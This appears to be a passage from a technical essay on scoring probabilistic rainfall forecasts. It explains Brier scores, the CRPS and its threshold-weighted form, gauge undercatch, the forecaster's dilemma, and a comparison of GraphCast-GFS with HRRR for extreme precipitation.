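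The fair score also assumes that the members are independent draws. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the score can fail if postprocessing makes the members depend on each other. Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, notes that ECMWF's way of generating members did not fully meet the requirements either. Where the requirements are met, he suggests that developers test new models with only a few members and use the computing time for more start dates. This would also add heavy-rain events to the test.

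### What the gauge missed

The rain-gauge measurements used as outcomes have errors too. Wind speeds up and becomes turbulent over the rim of a raised gauge and carries some drops past the opening (Muchan and Dixon, 2019, *Insights into rainfall undercatch for differing raingauges*). At one upland site, *Quantifying and Mitigating Wind-Induced Undercatch in Rainfall Measurements* (2018) found average losses of 11.2% for a gauge mounted at 0.5 m and 17.5% for one at 1.5 m.

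Such losses affect high thresholds most, because the number of events falls steeply there. If every German gauge missed 11.2% of the rain, it would record 30 mm as 26.6 mm. Interpolating between the published counts suggests that there would have been about 105 true events above 30 mm instead of the 76 recorded, so the gauges would have missed more than a quarter of them. They would have missed only about 7% of events above 5 mm. The actual losses are unknown and would depend on the wind and the gauge. A method trained on the same gauges is fitted to what they record, so its scores could look good even though its probabilities of heavy rain were too low.

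A gauge also measures rain at one point, while a weather model predicts an average over a grid box. A thunderstorm can bring 40 mm to the gauge and leave most of the box nearly dry, so a model with a perfect box average would still miss the event. Ben Bouallègue (2020) calls this mismatch the main source of observation uncertainty for surface weather. He recommends adding realistic local variation to each ensemble member before scoring the forecast, which gives a more accurate estimate of skill.

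Pappenberger, Ghelli and colleagues (2009) allowed for measurement errors, uneven gauge networks and interpolation when scoring forecasts of average rainfall over river catchments. This made little difference to the Brier skill score over 43 days in the summer of 2002. The effect could be larger for rain above 30 mm at a single gauge, because averaging over a catchment smooths out local downpours.

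## Can one number summarise all thresholds?

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up a forecast's Brier scores at every threshold. ECMWF uses a skill score based on the CRPS as one of its principal headline scores. Light and moderate rain account for most of the total, so a system's CRPS can improve while its forecasts of heavy rain get worse. Weighting the thresholds can shift the emphasis to heavy rain, but scores with different weights are no more comparable than Brier scores at different thresholds.

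### The Brier score at every threshold

Write BS(z) for the Brier score at threshold z. For rainfall, which cannot be negative, the score is

CRPS = ∫ BS(z) dz, from z = 0 upwards

The result is in millimetres. If a forecaster predicts exactly 12 mm and 7 mm falls, the squared error is 1 at every threshold between 7 and 12 mm and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is 5 mm, the ordinary absolute error. For an invented ensemble with members at 5, 12, 24 and 40 mm, on a day with 28 mm of rain, the sum is:

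| Thresholds | Forecast probability | Outcome | Squared difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 mm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–12 mm | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.44 mm |
| 12–24 mm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.00 mm |
| 24–28 mm | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5625 | 2.25 mm |
| 28–40 mm | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.75 mm |

The CRPS is 6.44 mm. The Brier score weights all cost-loss ratios equally, and the CRPS, which integrates the Brier score over thresholds in millimetres, also weights all thresholds equally. But it is uncertain whether rain will exceed 3 mm on far more days than it is for 33 mm, so the 3 mm threshold adds more to the average.

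### What each range of rainfall contributes

Gross and Möller publish Chi0's mean CRPS for each of the 12 German stations. It ranges from 0.75 mm at Berlin Tegel to 2.28 mm on the Zugspitze and averages 1.20 mm. Chi0's four Brier scores let us estimate how much of this average comes from thresholds above 5 mm, if we assume that the Brier score falls by a constant percentage per millimetre between the four thresholds and keeps falling at the same rate above 30 mm. The rest must come from thresholds below 5 mm.

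| Thresholds | Contribution to the CRPS | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 mm | 0.47 mm | 40% |
| 5–10 mm | 0.27 mm | 23% |
| 10–20 mm | 0.27 mm | 22% |
| 20–30 mm | 0.11 mm | 9% |
| Above 30 mm | 0.08 mm | 7% |

Suppose a new version of Chi0 lowers the Brier score by 5% at every threshold below 20 mm but raises it by 20% at every threshold above. The CRPS would improve by about 1%, but the skill score at 30 mm would fall from 0.21 to 0.06.

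The rainfall model of Yuval and colleagues shows a similar conflict. It beat the local climatology on all 15 forecast days when judged by CRPS, but only on the first seven when judged by the Brier score for heavy rain.

The same imbalance affects training. Gross and Möller chose Chi0's coefficients by minimising the CRPS over 30 days, in which a station averages only about 0.3 days with more than 30 mm. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) also trained Google's global weather model to minimise the CRPS.

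A single day can also distort the average CRPS. At Berlin Tegel, CSG0 had a mean CRPS of 1.72 mm, more than twice Chi0's. One day with a CRPS of 686 mm caused most of the gap, and without it CSG0's mean would have been 0.78 mm. Gross and Möller found no obvious reason for such values. Such days have little effect on the Brier score, because a single day's squared error cannot exceed 1.

### Categories, and two ways to average skill

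The *ranked probability score* (RPS) is the version for categories. It is the sum of the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities, which equals the sum of the Brier scores at the boundaries between categories. With boundaries at 5, 10, 20 and 30 mm, Chi0's RPS is 0.069 + 0.042 + 0.016 + 0.007 = 0.133. The 5 mm boundary accounts for 52% of this and the 30 mm boundary for 5%.

The weights depend on where the category boundaries are set. Chen and colleagues use the RPS both to train and to test QuantWeather, with five categories that are equally common at each place and time of year. The climatological forecast has Brier scores of 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16 at the four boundaries, so the boundary of the wettest category contributes a fifth of the total. That is a much larger share than 30 mm has in the German data, but the wettest category is not an extreme event, since it occurs 20% of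 the time.

Dividing by a reference does not settle how much each threshold should count. Chi0's four skill scores have a mean of 0.35. If we instead add up the four Brier scores, add up the four climatological scores, and take one minus the ratio, the result is 0.44. This second figure is the skill score for the RPS. Bradley and Schwartz (2011), in *Summary verification measures and their interpretation for ensemble forecasts*, interpret it, and the corresponding skill score for the CRPS, as weighted averages of the skill at each threshold. The weights are the climatological scores, p(1 − p):

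| Threshold | Chi0's skill score | Weight in the plain mean | Weight in the ratio of sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.479 | 25% | 56% |
| 10 mm | 0.427 | 25% | 31% |
| 20 mm | 0.299 | 25% | 9% |
| 30 mm | 0.214 | 25% | 4% |

The choice between the ratio of sums and the plain mean can change a ranking. A hypothetical rival with skill scores of 0.52, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.10 would beat Chi0 on the ratio of sums, by 0.46 to 0.44, but lose on the plain mean, by 0.33 to 0.35. The plain mean gives heavy rain more weight, but a quarter of the total weight goes to a score based on 76 events. The plain mean also depends on which thresholds the analyst includes. Adding 1 and 2 mm would make it mostly a measure of light rain.

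Neither average shows how skill changes with the threshold. For the Gaussian forecaster of constant quality, the CRPS skill score is 1 − √(1 − r). With r = 0.5 this is 0.29, while the same forecaster's Brier skill score is 0.33 for an event with a 50% base rate and 0.12 for one with a 1% base rate.

### Scoring only the days with heavy rain

Scoring only the days when heavy rain fell keeps dry days and light rain from dominating the score, but it rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk. Suppose heavy rain has a true probability of 10% every day, and an honest forecaster says 10% while an alarmist says 90%. On the days when heavy rain fell, the alarmist gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.81.

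| Forecaster | Brier score, days with heavy rain | Brier score, all days |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (10%) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Alarmist (90%) | 0.01 | 0.73 |

Judging forecasts only after disasters removes every false alarm from the record, so a forecaster who always said 100% would get a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the resulting problem, which is that a forecaster judged this way has to choose between honest forecasts and good scores.

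They demonstrated the dilemma with simulated outcomes from the Gaussian model, with a predictable share of one third. One forecaster used the predictable part correctly, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to the same forecast. Over all cases, the correct forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The dilemma is worst when the weather is hard to predict. In their simulations with a large enough predictable share, the correct forecaster scored better even on the extreme cases.

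Counting heavy-rain days more, without dropping the others, does not solve the problem. If days with the event count ten times as much, a forecaster who believes the probability is q minimises the expected score by stating

10q / (10q + 1 − q)

For q = 10%, this is 53%. Any weight that depends on the outcome distorts the best forecast in this way.

Selecting only days with extreme rainfall also makes good forecasts look too cautious. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same effect in retail, where people question a sales forecast after the strawberries have sold out by midday. Forecasts then seem to have underpredicted extreme outcomes even if they are calibrated. Selecting days by the forecast, for example all days with a stated probability above 30%, does not cause this problem, because the forecaster chose that probability before knowing the outcome.

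### Weighting the thresholds instead

The weight can depend on the threshold rather than on the rain that fell. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed this for comparing forecast distributions. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* is

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) BS(z) dz

where w(z) is zero or positive and fixed in advance. Every day still counts, and the score remains proper because it is a weighted sum of proper scores. Here are four possible weights, the last of them scaled to 1 at 5 mm:

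| Weight w(z) | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm | 30 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere (the ordinary CRPS) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 from 20 mm upwards, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Φ((z − 20)/5), a smooth rise around 20 mm | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1/(p(1 − p)) | 1 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 15 |

The fourth weight offsets the shrinking scale of the Brier score, so each millimetre of threshold counts equally in terms of skill. The weight grows very large at very high thresholds, and the analyst would have to cut it off at some amount.

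With the second weight, the calculation for an ensemble is simple. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) explain in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* that one raises every value below the threshold to the threshold and then computes the ordinary CRPS. The invented ensemble above becomes 20, 20, 24 and 40 mm, and its score on the day with 28 mm is 4.0 mm. If only 14 mm had fallen, the score would be 2.0 mm, the same as for a dry day. The ensemble is still penalised for the heavy rain it predicted, and this penalty keeps the alarmist from getting the best score.

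With a 20 mm threshold, the step weight treats a forecast of 19 mm the same as a forecast of a dry day. A smooth weight reduces this problem. Allen and colleagues also discuss an alternative that scores only the shape of the distribution above the threshold. It measures how well a forecast predicts the severity of an event, but not how well it predicts whether the event will happen, and it is undefined if no ensemble member exceeds the threshold.

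Weighting can change how large an improvement looks. In a rainfall example in *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), the relative advantage of three postprocessing methods over the raw ensemble grew when only thresholds above 30 mm counted, but the methods remained almost indistinguishable from one another.

Weighting a score towards particular thresholds does not necessarily make differences between forecasts easier to detect, because a weight that ignores most thresholds also discards most of the evidence. Lerch and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, using samples in which they expected five cases beyond the threshold. For extreme thresholds, tests with the unweighted logarithmic score identified the correct distribution much more often than tests with weighted scores.

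### Weighted scores need a reference too

*RainFlow* (2026), which estimates rainfall from infrared satellite images, uses fixed thresholds of 10 and 50 mm per hour so that scores are comparable across models. Fixed thresholds let readers compare several models at one threshold, but not one model's scores at different thresholds, because any model's score is smaller above 50 mm than above 10 mm.

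In the German data, Chi0 scores 0.27 mm with a weight of 1 between 10 and 20 mm, and 0.11 mm with the same weight between 20 and 30 mm. The climatological forecast scores about 0.43 mm for the lower range and 0.14 mm for the upper, so Chi0's skill falls from 0.38 to 0.26 even though its raw score improves by more than half.

Lerch and colleagues' simulation gives a second example, in which the quality of the forecasts is the same in every row:

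| Weight | Correct forecast | Climatological forecast | Skill of the correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Smooth rise around the 95th percentile | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.15 |
| 1 above the 95th percentile | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

Rounding means the last skill score could be anywhere between 0 and 0.10. Comparing scores with a reference removes most of the difference in scale, but skill still falls as the weight moves towards rarer events, as it does for the Brier skill score.

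The choice of unit also implicitly weights the thresholds. In a CRPS computed on the square root of rainfall, the step from 0 to 1 mm counts 11 times as much as the step from 30 to 31 mm. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) scores radar forecasts in dBZ, a logarithmic unit of echo strength in which "no echo" is −32.5. Differences among values too low to indicate rain dominated the CRPS, so the study counts only thresholds above 10 dBZ.

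### One comparison, two winners

*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* shows how much the choice of summary can matter. It compares GraphCast-GFS and HRRR over 973 forecast runs from January 2022 to August 2024, scoring forecasts up to 48 hours ahead against six-hour precipitation totals at US weather stations. Each model produces a single forecast, so Loveday and Hertneky treated the values at grid points around a station as an ensemble. They used areas of matching size for the two models, for example 3 × 3 points of GraphCast-GFS and 21 × 27 points of the much finer HRRR grid.

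| Comparison | All thresholds (CRPS) | Above the local 99th percentile (twCRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest grid point only | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast-GFS better throughout |
| Matched areas | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short lead times |

Judged by CRPS alone, HRRR was better at every lead time on matched areas, but the Brier scores by threshold show that its advantage came mainly from smaller amounts. Six hours ahead, HRRR was better below about 5 mm for every area size. At the highest thresholds and for the largest area, it was slightly better six hours ahead and slightly worse 30 hours ahead.

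GraphCast-GFS predicted heavy rain much less often than the stations recorded it, yet it had the best weighted score for extremes in the nearest-point comparison. This kind of comparison penalises a detailed model twice for putting a downpour 20 km from the right place, once for the false alarm and once for the miss, but penalises a smoother model that predicts no downpour only for the miss. Comparing forecasts and observations over a wider area reduces this double penalty, and it improved HRRR's score for extreme rain more than GraphCast-GFS's.
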